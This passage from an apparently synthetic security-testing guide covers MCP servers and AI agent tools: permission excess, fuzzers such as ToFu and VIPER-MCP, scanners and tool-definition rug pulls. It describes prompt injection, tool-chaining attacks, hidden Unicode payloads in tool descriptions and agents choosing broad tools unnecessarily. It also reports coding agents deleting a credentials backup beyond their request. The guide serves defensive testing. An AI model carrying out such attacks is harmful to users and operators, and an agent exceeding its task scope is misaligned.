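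To validate the program, the researchers checked a random sample of 100 projects by hand, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript.

| Task | Missed, Python | False alarms, Python | Missed, JavaScript/TypeScript | False alarms, JavaScript/TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | 5.92% | 7.40% | 0% | 8.04% |
| Detecting authorization | 7.70% | 4.20% | 9.90% | 4.80% |
| Detecting sensitive operations | 6.00% | 9.00% | 4.00% | 8.00% |

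The 7.40% figure doesn't fit the others. The Python projects contained 321 tools, so the program found 302 of them. It reported 338, so 36 of its reports, or 10.7%, were wrong.

The authorization row has more effect on the headline figure of 46.4%. When the program misses a check, it can class a safe server as insecure. It misses checks about twice as often as it reports ones that don't exist, so the headline figure may be somewhat high. The researchers give no error rate for the final verdict, which combines all three tasks.

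An insecure verdict also does not mean that an attacker can get in. The researchers tested no live services, and their attack assumes that the attacker can reach the server. In a separate review of 87 popular MCP projects, they found 8 (about 9%) with flaws that could let a remote attacker run commands. That figure is a better guide to how common serious, exploitable faults are in well-known projects.

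### Local servers with one user

A server on one person's laptop sometimes needs no caller check, as developers often argue. If it uses only standard input and output, other programs have no address to call. A hostile program running under the same user account could probably read the server's credentials from its settings file anyway, so a check would add little.

The argument fails once the server listens on a network port. Other accounts on the laptop may then be able to call it, and so may other machines if the developer opened it to the network. Even a port restricted to the laptop can be reached from a web page through DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's domain name switches to the laptop's own address after the page loads. The Model Context Protocol guide recommends standard input and output for local servers. If a server doesn't use them, the guide advises requiring a token or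 using a channel with restricted access.

The kinds of tools developers run on their own machines also end up online. Padilla counted 687 tools for running system commands, all advertised without a login requirement, across 640 internet-facing servers.

A local server can also have many users. If the shop's website starts the order server on its own machine, the server has one client, but that client passes on requests from every customer. The website must either check who owns each order before calling the tool or send the server a customer ID taken from the login session, never from the model's output.

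The tester lists the machine's open ports while the server is running, then tries a harmless call from a second user account, a second computer and a web page on a test domain. If all three calls fail and the host serves only one person, the tester can accept the missing caller check and record the conditions. Adding a network proxy or a second user would mean running the tests again.

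## Measuring and reducing excessive permissions

A server can check every caller correctly and still hold permissions that no caller's task requires. These extra permissions can lead to harm even without an attack. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that three of four coding agents, given a harmless request to tidy up a folder, deleted a backup of credentials along with the rubbish.

Excess is the set of permissions that a product holds and its stated tasks don't require:

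`excess = granted permissions − permissions the tasks require`

The tester counts operations. An operation is one kind of action on one kind of record, such as reading orders or deleting customer records. Suppose the shop assistant's four credentials permit 40 operations.

| Credential | Permitted | Needed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database account (read, add, change and delete in four tables) | 16 | 3 | 13 |
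| Payment key | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Mail account | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Website account | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The excess is 30 of the 40 operations, or 75% of the grant.

### Granted, reachable, used and needed

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four sets of permissions: those a system grants, those an agent can reach, those the agent uses and those its task requires. At the shop, the four sets differ in size.

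| Set | Meaning at the shop | Operations | Where the tester finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | What the credentials permit | 40 | Token scopes, cloud roles, database grants |
| Reachable | What the model could do through the tools | 23 | Tool definitions and code |
| Used | What the product did last month | 9 | Logs of the backend systems |
| Needed | What the stated tasks require | 10 | Task descriptions, confirmed by tests |

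The database tool accepts any query, so it reaches all 16 database operations, including 13 it doesn't need. The other tools reach only the 7 operations they need. A prompt injection could therefore use 13 excess operations, all through the database tool. No current tool reaches the other 17 excess operations, but someone who stole a credential could still use them, and a developer could make them reachable by adding a tool.

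The tester has to list every operation that each scope or role allows, because its name rarely shows them all. Google and Microsoft publish tables that match scopes to operations. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, used these tables to determine which operations are covered by the scopes across 517 Google APIs and by 919 Microsoft permissions. For a database account, the tester also includes permissions inherited from a group and those open to every account.

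Tool definitions and code show which operations are reachable. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that GitHub's official MCP server offers more than 90 tools, including one that deletes files. A team that connects the server only to read code reviews also gets all the other tools, unless the host filters them. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) found network operations in 1,438 of 2,562 servers, system operations in 1,237 and file operations in 613, but the counts don't show how many of those servers needed the operations.

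To build the needed set, the tester starts with a list of tasks from the owner, including yearly ones, and writes down the operations in each. The list must describe the current product because, as *MCP-38* warns, servers request more scopes for new features and keep them after developers retire those features.

### Why logs are a poor guide to need

The operation missing from the shop's logs cancels a refund that a support worker issued by mistake. If this happens about three times a year at random, there is a 78% chance that it won't happen in a given month. Cutting the grant to the 9 logged operations would remove one more permission, but the next worker who issued a refund by mistake would be unable to cancel it. Even a full year of logs would miss the operation about 5% of the time.

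Usage logs can also make a permission look necessary when it isn't. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that diagnosed failed software releases. In 31% of its runs, the agent searched the release logs with a tool that could run any system command. When the researchers removed that tool, the agent read copies of the same logs through a narrower one and still finished. Removing the narrower tool cut the success rate from 93% to 5%.

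Luo and colleagues also compared ways to predict whether a task needs a tool. When they removed one or two tools, a rule based on how often agents called each tool was right 66.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% for a model trained on the results of removal experiments. Call logs are still useful for choosing which permissions to question first.

### Ranking excess by consequence

A raw count gives the same weight to reading the product list as to deleting every customer record. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) weights each excess action by whether someone can undo it and whom it affects. Here are those weights applied to the shop's 30 excess operations.

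| Effect | Weight | Example at the shop | Operations | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible read or draft that affects only the user | 1 | Read the product table | 12 | 12 |
| Reversible action that affects someone else | 3 | Change a delivery date | 8 | 24 |
| Irreversible action that affects only the user | 9 | Delete a product description | 6 | 54 |
| Irreversible action that affects someone else or moves money | 27 | Delete all customer records | 4 | 108 |

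Removing the 12 mildest operations would cut the count by 40% but the weighted total by only 6%. Removing the 4 most serious would cut the count by 13% and the weighted total by 55%.

Choosing the weights takes judgement, and reasonable measures can give different results. Xu gives the example of reading a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One scope that is sufficient for this task covers 286 operations in 10 services, including writes. Another covers 565 operations in 27 services but allows only reads. Neither contains the other, so the better choice depends on whether the owner worries more about damage or disclosure. Xu found that roughly 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks grouped by resource had no single smallest grant. The tasks came from the companies' own tables rather than from real agents, so the rates in practice may differ.

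A vendor's risk label isn't enough to make the choice either. Microsoft gives its highest privilege level to two permissions that can each manage permission grants, although one reaches 355 endpoints and the other reaches 11. The permission with 11 endpoints is still dangerous because its holder can create new grants. The tester should therefore separately report the number of operations, the worst outcome and whether the owner could reverse that outcome.

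The tester also checks combinations of tools, because an attacker could use one tool to search customer records and another to email them out. For each tool that returns sensitive data, the tester lists the tools that could send that data elsewhere.

A necessary operation can also allow more access than it needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies least privilege to a call's arguments and the data it returns, as well as to the list of tools. For example, an order lookup probably doesn't need to return payment details to the model, even if it checks ownership. The tester therefore records which rows and fields each of the 10 needed operations requires.

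### Testing the limits

In the test copy of the product, the tester first takes the product's own credential, connects directly to each backend and attempts the operations outside the needed set. For a database, a harmless way to test for delete permission is a command that matches no rows:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders WHERE 1 = 0;
```

The test passes if the database returns a permission error and fails if it reports that zero rows were deleted, since that result means the account could have deleted real ones.

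Next, the tester checks every tool that its developer describes as read-only. The tester tries to make a change through the tool, then tries the same change directly with the tool's credential. If only the second attempt works, the tool's code is the only barrier, and one coding mistake could remove it. The tester also compares the database before and after an ordinary read, since some queries call functions that write data. A tool that passes these checks can still have broad access, since the read-only BigQuery scope above reaches 27 services.

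The tester then looks for general-purpose tools, such as those that run system commands, accept free-form queries or fetch any web address. OWASP recommends replacing them with specific ones, such as a tool that writes one kind of file instead of a system shell. For each general-purpose tool, the tester checks which stated tasks need it and whether a few fixed functions could replace it.

Giving a model both a broad tool and a narrow one and trusting it to choose is risky. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones. Every tool could do the job, but the narrow ones sometimes returned temporary errors. Six models used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10%, mostly after errors. It went straight to a broad tool in 5 tasks, after trying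 one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Instructions to prefer narrow tools helped less once tools began to fail. The tester can check for this behaviour by making the order-lookup tool time out and watching whether the assistant turns to the database tool.

Finally, the tester removes permissions and reruns the normal tasks. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, use this method to find malicious instructions in the files that coding agents read for project rules. Adapted to the shop, it has five steps:

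1. Run the task with every permission and check the outcome independently, for example by looking for the refund in the payment company's test account.
2. Reset the data, remove one permission and try the operation directly. If it still works, another permission covers it and the test can't continue.
3. Run the task again with the same instructions, model and time limit.
4. Record the permission as unnecessary for that task if the outcome is correct. Restore it and test the next one.
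5. Remove all the unnecessary permissions together and run every task again.

The last step catches substitutes. If either of two tools can complete a task, removing each one separately will make both look unnecessary.

If the assistant completes a task even once without a permission, the task doesn't require it, provided that the restriction was enforced and the check for success was sound. One failure is only weak evidence that the permission is needed, because models sometimes fail anyway. An assistant that normally completes a task 80% of the time fails about one run in five even with every permission, but it would fail five runs in a row by chance only about 0.03% of the time.

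Shi and colleagues' program flagged all 314 malicious rule files and 3 of 85 harmless ones. The test took an average of 44 seconds and cost $0.22 per harmless file. Every run used the same small task, renaming a function, so the program would flag a permission that another legitimate job needs. The shop therefore has to rerun all its tasks, including the cancelled refund.

### Scanning servers with mcp-sec-audit

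Scanners can speed up the search for powerful operations. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, an open-source scanner by a different team from MCPAuthChecker's.

The scanner's static analysis searches Python code and tool descriptions for words and patterns associated with actions such as running commands, writing files and opening network connections. Its dynamic analysis starts the server in an isolated container and sends it hostile inputs, including attempts to run system commands or read files outside the permitted folder. Meanwhile, a monitor in the operating system's kernel records the server's system calls, which are its requests to open files, start programs or use the network. The scanner adds up the evidence, gives the server a risk score out of 100 and suggests precautions, such as making a folder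 read-only.

| Test set | Static result | Dynamic result |
|---|---|---|
| One malicious tool written for the test | Found all three kinds of powerful operation | Not tested |
| 491 samples from MCPTox, a set of attacks built on 45 real servers | Flagged 367 (74.7%) | Not tested |
| 9 deliberately vulnerable servers | Flagged 2, both in Python | Flagged all 9 |

The static part missed all seven JavaScript servers because it can't analyse that language. The paper also reports 100% detection on MCPTox, but that figure covers only samples with explicit signs of a powerful operation, so it mostly shows that the rules match the patterns they list.

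The perfect dynamic result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, although their faults ranged from outdated packages to misleading names. The scanner may have been reacting to behaviour that all five share, such as the way they start. The test included no safe servers and the researchers give no false-positive rate, so the scanner might flag many safe servers too.

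Huang, Huang and Milani Fard suggest blocking a software release when the scanner rates it "critical", but they report no server or sample rated above "high", and every MCPTox sample scored "low" or "medium". That check would have let all of these servers and samples through.

The dynamic part needs Linux and a container with special privileges, and it can record only the behavior its inputs trigger. Both parts detect what a server can do, but not what its tasks require. A file-writing tool gets a warning even if writing files is its job, so the tester still has to subtract the capabilities the server needs from those detected.

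### Research on minimal permissions

Several research systems try to work out automatically which permissions an agent needs. Luo and colleagues' system, PRISM, removes tools in a simulated environment to learn which ones each kind of task needs, then groups tasks into roles with fixed tool lists. Across 325 tasks and 160 tools, it cut the average number of tools per role from 45.7 to 9.9. Agents completed 78.2% of tasks, compared with 79.4% when they had every tool. In 486 prompt injection tests, the share in which an agent carried out at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2% to 6.1%. Most of the remaining failures came from tasks that needed permission to make changes.

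*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts both which tools an agent can call and which arguments it can pass to them. A model reads the user's request and writes rules, such as one that allows messages only to Alice. Ordinary code enforces the rules, so a prompt injection can't bypass them. The model may propose changes as the task proceeds. The system applies any change that narrows the rules and requires approval for any that widens them.

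Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second test set. Task success stayed close to its original level on both. In those runs, every proposed expansion of permissions was approved automatically. When people reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

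An agent can still have substantial excess permissions when few attacks succeed, because the attacker may not have tried the right call. Sharma and colleagues therefore test each defence on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks by presenting it with calls that the task doesn't need. The table shows how much of that excess, weighted by harm, each defence would allow, and how many tasks the agent completed without and with the defence. Claude Sonnet 5 made the permission decisions or wrote the rules in every row.

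| Defence | How it decides | Weighted excess allowed | Tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call | 8.1% | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| CaMeL | Rules track where each piece of data came from | 9.0% | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Progent | A model writes and updates rules for each task | 10.3% | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A | A model writes the rules once for each task | 11.1% | 85.6%, 50.5% |
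| Claude Code's Auto mode | A built-in classifier judges each call | 30.1% | 92.4%, 89.0% |

Progent and AC4A allow almost the same excess, but AC4A lowers task completion by 35 percentage points, while Progent does not lower it. Comparing only their security scores would miss this difference. Some rows used different agents, so the fairest comparison is between the two completion figures within a row. AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of the labels that mark a call as needed or excessive, and the rest depend on the researchers' rules for generating calls.

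Sharma and colleagues also tested simple lists of permitted calls. A list that named the right tools but allowed any arguments left 35.5% of the weighted excess open. A list that also specified the exact arguments left 0.2%, but the researchers wrote it from the known solutions, which a real product doesn't have. The gap suggests that reducing excessive permissions requires limiting the arguments as well as the tools.

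### What each remedy costs

Only 9 of the 35 developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026) described limiting the data or tools their agents could use. One reason may be that every restriction risks blocking legitimate work.

| Remedy | Excess it removes | What it leaves | Evidence of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower tools | Unused functions and free-form input | Wrong arguments to a permitted tool | PRISM lost 1.2 points of task success |
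| Short-lived tokens for one task | Permissions left over from earlier work | Misuse while the token is valid | Rules fixed at the first request broke most follow-up tasks |
| The user's own permissions | Access to other people's records | Everything else the user may do | Jobs with no user present need another arrangement |
| Approval for consequential actions | Actions that a reviewer refuses | Actions that a reviewer wrongly approves | 6% of Progent's rule changes needed approval |

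The main drawback of narrower tools is the developer time they require. They also fail when a legitimate request falls outside their fixed functions, so the owner needs a way to notice refusals and add missing functions. Broad restrictions on the whole machine can be far more disruptive. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks with no administrator rights, a mostly read-only disk and a short list of permitted network addresses. Success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and spending per task rose by between 16% and 167%, partly because blocked agents often kept trying until time ran out. Seven of the tasks were impossible under the restrictions, so part of the drop in success was unavoidable. A tester who tightens permissions should track spending as well as the success rate.

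Short-lived tokens limit how long an assistant holds permissions it doesn't need. Suppose a support worker asks the assistant to look up an order, refund it and email the customer, and each step needs a different permission. If the assistant holds all three permissions throughout, it has two unneeded permissions at each step, for a total of 6 under Yu and colleagues' measure. If it gains each permission when first needed and keeps it, the total would be 3. If each permission expires after its step, the total would be 0.

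Yu and colleagues tested expiring permissions on one simulated email task with a small model. A planted instruction caused an unauthorized second email in all nine runs where the permission to send email persisted, and in none of the three where it expired. The agent completed its assigned task in every run. However, the researchers had told the system exactly which permission each step required, which a real product would have to work out itself.

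Permission rules written for one request can block the next. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested agents in conversations with two requests. Agents completed the second request in 41 of 60 conversations when Progent wrote new rules for it, but in only 7 of 60 when the rules from the first request stayed in force. A system that issues a token for one task must therefore be able to replace it quickly and in a controlled way when the user moves to another task. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that narrow tokens require extra systems to issue and manage them.

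If the product acts with the user's own permissions, as Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* also recommends, customers can't access each other's orders. This gives much less protection when the user is a support worker, who is allowed to search every customer record. The product should therefore be limited to actions that the worker is allowed to take and the current task requires. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes a system that derives these limits from the user's request, down to details such as the recipient and amount of a payment. The system alerts the user before forbidding a call, so a vague request can lead to an interruption.

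Approval requests take up people's attention. PRISM asked for confirmation in 6.8% of sessions because it couldn't determine which role fitted the task. At that rate, a shop with 1,000 conversations a day would have 68 interruptions. Approvals can also lead to excessive permissions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes how permissions gradually widen when users choose "Always Allow" or click through requests without reading them. The tester should check whether saved approvals expire and whether an approval for one refund also covers the next.

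An automatic reviewer reduces the interruptions but makes its own mistakes. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that its approval classifier missed 17% of 52 actions (about 9) that went beyond the user's request. A separate test is needed to find out whether human reviewers do better when an attacker has shaped the request.

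The shop should start by replacing the database tool's free-form input with fixed queries. This would block all 13 excess operations the model can reach, without adding any prompts. Next, the owner can reduce the operations the credentials allow from 40 to 10, first removing the four that could cause irreversible harm to customers or move money. Order lookups should use the customer's identity, and approval can then be required only for refunds above an amount the owner chooses. After each change, the tester retries the forbidden operations and repeats the full set of normal tasks, including the cancelled refund.

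## Testing the tools themselves and changes to their definitions

A tool with narrow permissions can still have flaws in its code. The support worker is allowed to search customer records, but if the search tool builds its database query carelessly, an odd search term could change what the query does. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a guide from Burp Suite maker PortSwigger, describes an MCP server as a web API that can have the same flaws as any other.

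A harmful value can reach a tool without coming from the caller, because the model fills in the tool's arguments and may copy them from a web page or an email. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) describes asking a model to repeat a piece of text laid out as a tool call. All six host frameworks tested ran the repeated text as a real call. Each tool therefore has to check its own arguments, whoever the caller is.

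### Faults in a tool's code

The tester calls each tool directly in the test copy, starting with an ordinary value.

| Fault | Unsafe data path | Harmless test | Evidence that confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe system command | The tool puts an argument into a line of text that the system's command shell interprets | Use a made-up file name that contains a space and quotation marks | The process log shows the shell splitting the name or reporting an unmatched quotation mark |
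| Unsafe database query | The tool joins an argument to the text of a query | Search for the surname O'Brien | The database reports a syntax error at the apostrophe |
| File access outside the allowed folder (path traversal) | The tool adds an argument to a folder path without checking where the result leads | Put a file with a unique phrase beside the allowed folder, then request it by its full path, by a relative path and through a link | The phrase appears in the reply, or the file log shows that the server opened the file |
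| Request to an internal address | The tool fetches any address it receives | Supply the address of a listener on the private test network | The listener records a request with the test's unique number |
| Ignored input rules | The tool publishes limits on its inputs, but its code doesn't apply them | If the limit is $50, request a $51 refund in the payment company's test mode | The test account shows the refund |
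| Secrets in error messages | The tool returns the full text of an internal error | Put a fake password in the test settings, stop the test database and call the tool | The fake password appears in the reply |
| Unescaped output or logs | The tool copies an argument into a web page or log unchanged | Send a word marked up as bold, then a value with a line break | The page shows bold text, or the log shows an extra line |

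The tester repeats the relevant tests for every argument, including fields nested inside other fields, because developers often protect one and forget the next.

A flaw in a tool may be hard to see from outside. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, describe a messaging tool that extracts a project number from a web address. The developers expected a number but accepted any text, and the tool used that text in a file path. A tester who tried only unusual file names would have missed the flaw, because the tool has no file name argument. In another server, a tool for writing files put the destination path into a shell command that ran with administrator rights.

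Sun and colleagues found three common repairs in the servers they studied. Developers can pass a program's name and arguments separately, so that no shell interprets the text. They can accept only values on a fixed list. For files, they can work out the final path, following any links, before checking that it is inside the allowed folder. The first repair is the strongest for commands because it removes the unsafe step, while the second depends on a complete list and the third on a check in the right place.

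### The October 2026 report of 253 vulnerabilities

*Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, October 2026) reports on Ananto and colleagues' study of 273 open-source MCP servers. Their program, ToFu, tests tools by fuzzing, which means sending them large numbers of altered inputs.

Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, but a tool that returns a forbidden file doesn't crash. The fuzzer ToFu uses a language model to read the tool's description, select suitable checks from a set of 74 and suggest starting inputs. ToFu then alters those inputs for 60 seconds per tool, at roughly 45 calls a second. Ordinary code, not the model, decides whether a call failed a check. In Python servers, ToFu can also record the files, programs and network addresses that the tool uses.

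One tool in the study takes screenshots of web pages. Its code checked only that the input was a valid address, so it also accepted addresses of files on the server's disk and returned screenshots of them. The word "webpage" in the tool's description was the only sign that this was a fault.

ToFu produced 508 candidate bugs. The researchers tried to reproduce each one and read the code to learn what the tool was meant to do. They rejected 103 as not vulnerable and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253.

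| Type of bug | Confirmed |
|---|---|
| Unescaped output | 115 |
| File access outside the allowed folder | 64 |
| Unescaped text in logs | 58 |
| Request to a forbidden address | 7 |
| Data sent out of the system | 5 |
| Unsafe system command | 3 |
| Temporary file left behind | 1 |

The 253 bugs affect 343 tools because several tools can share the same faulty code. The bugs occur in 118 servers, 43% of those tested. About two thirds of the bugs are unescaped output or log text, which usually does less damage than an unsafe command. Unescaped output, for example, can run a script only if a browser displays it.

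The share of faulty tools is harder to state. The 343 are 10% of the 3,405 tools the researchers extracted, but many of those tools never ran. Three later runs of ToFu on the same servers each executed about 1,500 tools, so the rate among working tools was probably much higher. The sample is also selective, because only 273 of the 482 servers the researchers had prepared had a tool that returned a successful result without hitting an obstacle such as a missing account.

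A single run doesn't find everything. The three later runs reported 436, 428 and 427 candidate bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. Testers should run a fuzzer several times and combine the results.

Testing should also run on an isolated machine. During the study, one server deleted files outside its folder, another closed terminal sessions it didn't own, and a third started programs without limit.

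### VIPER-MCP's source-code analysis

VIPER-MCP first uses taint analysis on the code to trace a value from where it enters the program to a dangerous operation, such as running a command. A second search identifies which tool contains that path, so that the next stage can call that tool.

Next, a language model writes ordinary-looking requests intended to make an agent call the tool with a harmful value. Monitoring code in the server records whether the value reaches the dangerous operation. The program rewrites the request if the agent chose the wrong tool, or changes the value if the agent chose the right tool but the value didn't reach the operation. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per server.

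Sun and colleagues ran a testing program on 39,884 public code repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, each with a visible effect in a test. By the time they published, 67 had entries in the public CVE catalogue. The program looks for only three kinds of fault: unsafe commands, requests to forbidden addresses, and file access outside the allowed folder.

VIPER-MCP found faults in 120 of 130 vulnerable servers, a published miss rate of 7.7%, and raised no false alarms on 130 safe ones. However, 67 of the vulnerable servers were in the test set because VIPER-MCP had already found their faults. The researchers attribute all ten misses to kinds of fault that the program doesn't cover, so the misses must be among the other 63 servers, which makes the miss rate on those 16%.

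The results also depend on which model writes the attacks. In a separate comparison on the 130 vulnerable servers, the best combination of models triggered faults in 88. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored the requests, the total was never higher than 2, because the model refused to help. An owner who gets a clean result from such a test should check the logs for refusals.

Agents also altered harmful values before passing them on. In one case, the agent kept removing or escaping the quotation marks, and the value arrived intact only after several rewrites of the request. These alterations are an unreliable protection, as is a model's refusal in the chat.

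### What static and dynamic tests miss

Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu and VIPER-MCP on the same 273 servers. ToFu found confirmed bugs in 118. VIPER-MCP's code analysis flagged 48, and its agent confirmed an exploit in 11. The comparison favours ToFu because ToFu's developers ran it and most of the bugs ToFu found are of kinds that VIPER-MCP doesn't look for. In the three classes that both programs cover, ToFu found 74 confirmed bugs.

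| Situation | Static test (reading the code) | Dynamic test (running the tool) |
|---|---|---|
| The tool needs an account that the tester lacks | Can still find the fault | Usually stops at the login |
| Another check blocks the harmful value | May report a fault that nobody can trigger | Shows the refusal |
| The rule exists only in the tool's description | Misses the fault unless someone has written a search for it | Finds the fault if a test covers that rule |
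| The fault has no visible effect in a single call, such as a clash between two simultaneous file operations | Can find it | Usually misses it |
| The tool is meant to run commands | Often flags it anyway | May count normal use as an attack |

The first row accounts for many of ToFu's gaps. On one server, ToFu called all 123 tools, but only one returned a successful result because the others failed at the login. Among servers that other programs flagged and ToFu didn't, about 63% failed to start, hung, or rejected every input before the tool's main code ran. A report of "no faults found" should therefore include the number of tools that returned a successful result.

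Dynamic confirmation can miss a real fault when the test input is poorly chosen. VIPER-MCP's code analysis found 18 suspicious paths in one server, but its agent confirmed none of them because it tried a harmless public address instead of an internal one. ToFu found a real fault in the same server. The case in the last row led VIPER-MCP to the opposite error. Four of its 11 confirmed exploits should not have counted, because they were in tools whose purpose is to run code, and its own rules exclude such tools.

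Simple pattern matching produces many more false alarms. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) checked 42 automated flags for unsafe commands and found that only 7 were real. Accuracy depends on how much of the program the scanner has to analyse. For dependencies with no fixed version, which a scanner can recognise from one line of a file, 39 of 42 flags were real.

Some faults appear only when two tools work together. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses those on a forbidden list. An attacker can write a forbidden command into a file with the first tool and run the file with the second. Neither tool's code refers to the other, so tracing calls doesn't reveal the connection.

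Their scanner, SCAN-MCP, uses a language model to identify tools that could pass something to each other, then uses ordinary code to discard implausible chains. It produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers, and 8,422 of the reports involved more than one tool. The researchers checked 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and confirmed 124, including 19 of 20 chains. None of the 19 attacks worked when they tried only the last tool in the chain. On the same sample, they confirmed 27 of 141 reports from Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, which reported no chains.

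The other 26,973 reports are unconfirmed. Applying the sample's 83% success rate to them would be risky, because the sample averaged 1.5 reports per server and the full collection averaged 2.7. SCAN-MCP's filters also remove real faults. With the filters off, the researchers confirmed 44 more faults but also got several hundred more false or unconfirmed reports.

For the shop, the practical order is to scan the code, test each flagged path with a harmless value, and then run every tool, including those the scan did not flag. The tester also lists the pairs of tools in which one reads something the other writes, and tests each pair.

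### The Corvus audit

The studies above used copies of public code, but in July 2026 Padilla tested live servers on the internet with two programs. The first, Petrel, searched eleven sources for servers: public certificate logs, GitHub, Hugging Face, the package registries npm and PyPI, the MCP directories Smithery, glama.ai and pulsemcp.com, and the internet scanners Censys, FOFA and Shodan. The second, Corvus, tested the servers with 13 static modules, which examine what a server publishes about itself, and 21 dynamic modules, which send it requests.

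| Stage | Count | What the count means |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed servers | 640 | The server completed an MCP handshake in at least one of four scans |
| Tested servers | 414 | Corvus could run its full set of tests |
| Automated flags other than authentication | 275 | A server matched one of nine types of fault, and some servers matched several |
| Reportable vulnerabilities | 68 | Padilla checked the fault by hand and wrote a security advisory |
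| Public advisories | 19 | Other people can examine the details; the other 49 were still confidential |

Automated checks flagged 38 servers for unsafe commands, 29 for requests to forbidden addresses, 47 for suspicious tool definitions and 18 for exposed tokens. Corvus scores each flag from 0 to 100, and a score of 70 or more leads to a manual check. A match on wording alone scores below 40. The paper doesn't divide the 68 advisories by type, so readers can't work out how many of the 38 servers flagged for unsafe commands had that fault. Padilla hasn't yet measured how often each module is right.

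The evidence for one of the 68 is a delayed reply. Padilla gave a server's web-fetching tool the internal address that supplies credentials on many cloud machines. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request, and Corvus treats a difference of more than 5 seconds as confirmation. But the paper describes the baseline once as a request to an unreachable address, which would show how quickly the tool fails, and once as a benign request, which would show how quickly it succeeds.

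With either baseline, the delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but doesn't show that it succeeded. A cloud machine's credential service normally answers in a fraction of a second, so 11.9 seconds could easily be a failed attempt timing out. Padilla goes too far in concluding that the credentials were accessible. The tool did have a fault, because it accepted any address, and the repair limited it to approved ones. A request arriving at a listener would have been much better evidence. If timing is the only evidence, the tester should repeat both requests many times in random order.

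The sample leaves out many MCP servers because it has no local servers and none that demanded a login at the first request. Another 226 confirmed servers didn't get the full tests, some because they rejected the probes or went offline. A single author wrote the audit's programs, ran them and judged the results. The public advisories partly make up for this because maintainers and other researchers can check them.

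Of the 464 servers that Petrel confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were missing from the scan three days later. They may have shut down, moved or gone offline briefly. Nine of the missing servers had a critical rating. The paper describes these nine as repaired or shut down, but later rightly notes that disappearance doesn't prove a repair. An owner who gets a report about a server that has since moved should test the new address.

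Padilla justified testing other people's servers by saying that they were public, required no login and received only minimal probes. The shop's tester still needs the owner's written permission, because the lack of a login requirement doesn't mean the owner has consented to testing.

### Why tool descriptions need their own tests

Corvus also requests each server's tool list twice, about 30 seconds apart, and reports any unannounced change. This check would miss a change made the following week. Tool definitions need longer monitoring because they affect what the model does, even when the tool's code is sound.

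The model uses each description as guidance on when and how to use the tool. If the order-lookup description contains an instruction to fetch the customer's full record first and include it in the request, the model may do so, sending the lookup server personal data it doesn't need. Since the host merges the tool lists from all its servers, a description from one server can change how the model uses another's tools.

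A description may also be wrong without malice. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) studied 2,214 servers and found widespread mismatches between descriptions and code, including side effects that the descriptions didn't mention. The tester compares each description with the operations recorded while the tool runs. A tool described as only reading orders fails if it also writes a file or contacts an unlisted address.

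To test how a tool's description affects the model, the tester runs the same tasks several times with the supplied description and several times with a plain one-line version. If the supplied description leads to extra calls or extra data in the arguments, someone needs to find out why.

The approval screen also needs testing. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes text written in characters that a screen doesn't display but a model can read. To check for this, the tester adds a harmless invisible phrase to a test tool's description and sees whether the approval screen shows it or gives a warning.

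### Recording, comparing and re-approving definitions

A tool can change after someone has approved it, and attacks that exploit this are called rug pulls. *MCP-38* lists several forms, including changing a tool's description after a security review and changing its code but not its description. MCP lets a server announce that its tool list has changed, but doesn't require the host to ask for approval again.

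*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined eight MCP clients, developer kits and scanners. Six did not ask for new approval when a tool began to accept more kinds of input, and the paper could not determine what the other two do. The editor VS Code, for example, attaches an approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the change.

The shop can keep its own record:

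1. Request the full tool list with each caller's token. Save the raw reply, the server's address and the package version.
2. Have a named person read each definition against the code or the recorded behaviour, and approve it.
3. Calculate a digest of each approved definition, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Put the fields in a fixed order first, so that a harmless reordering doesn't count as a change, but keep every character of the description.
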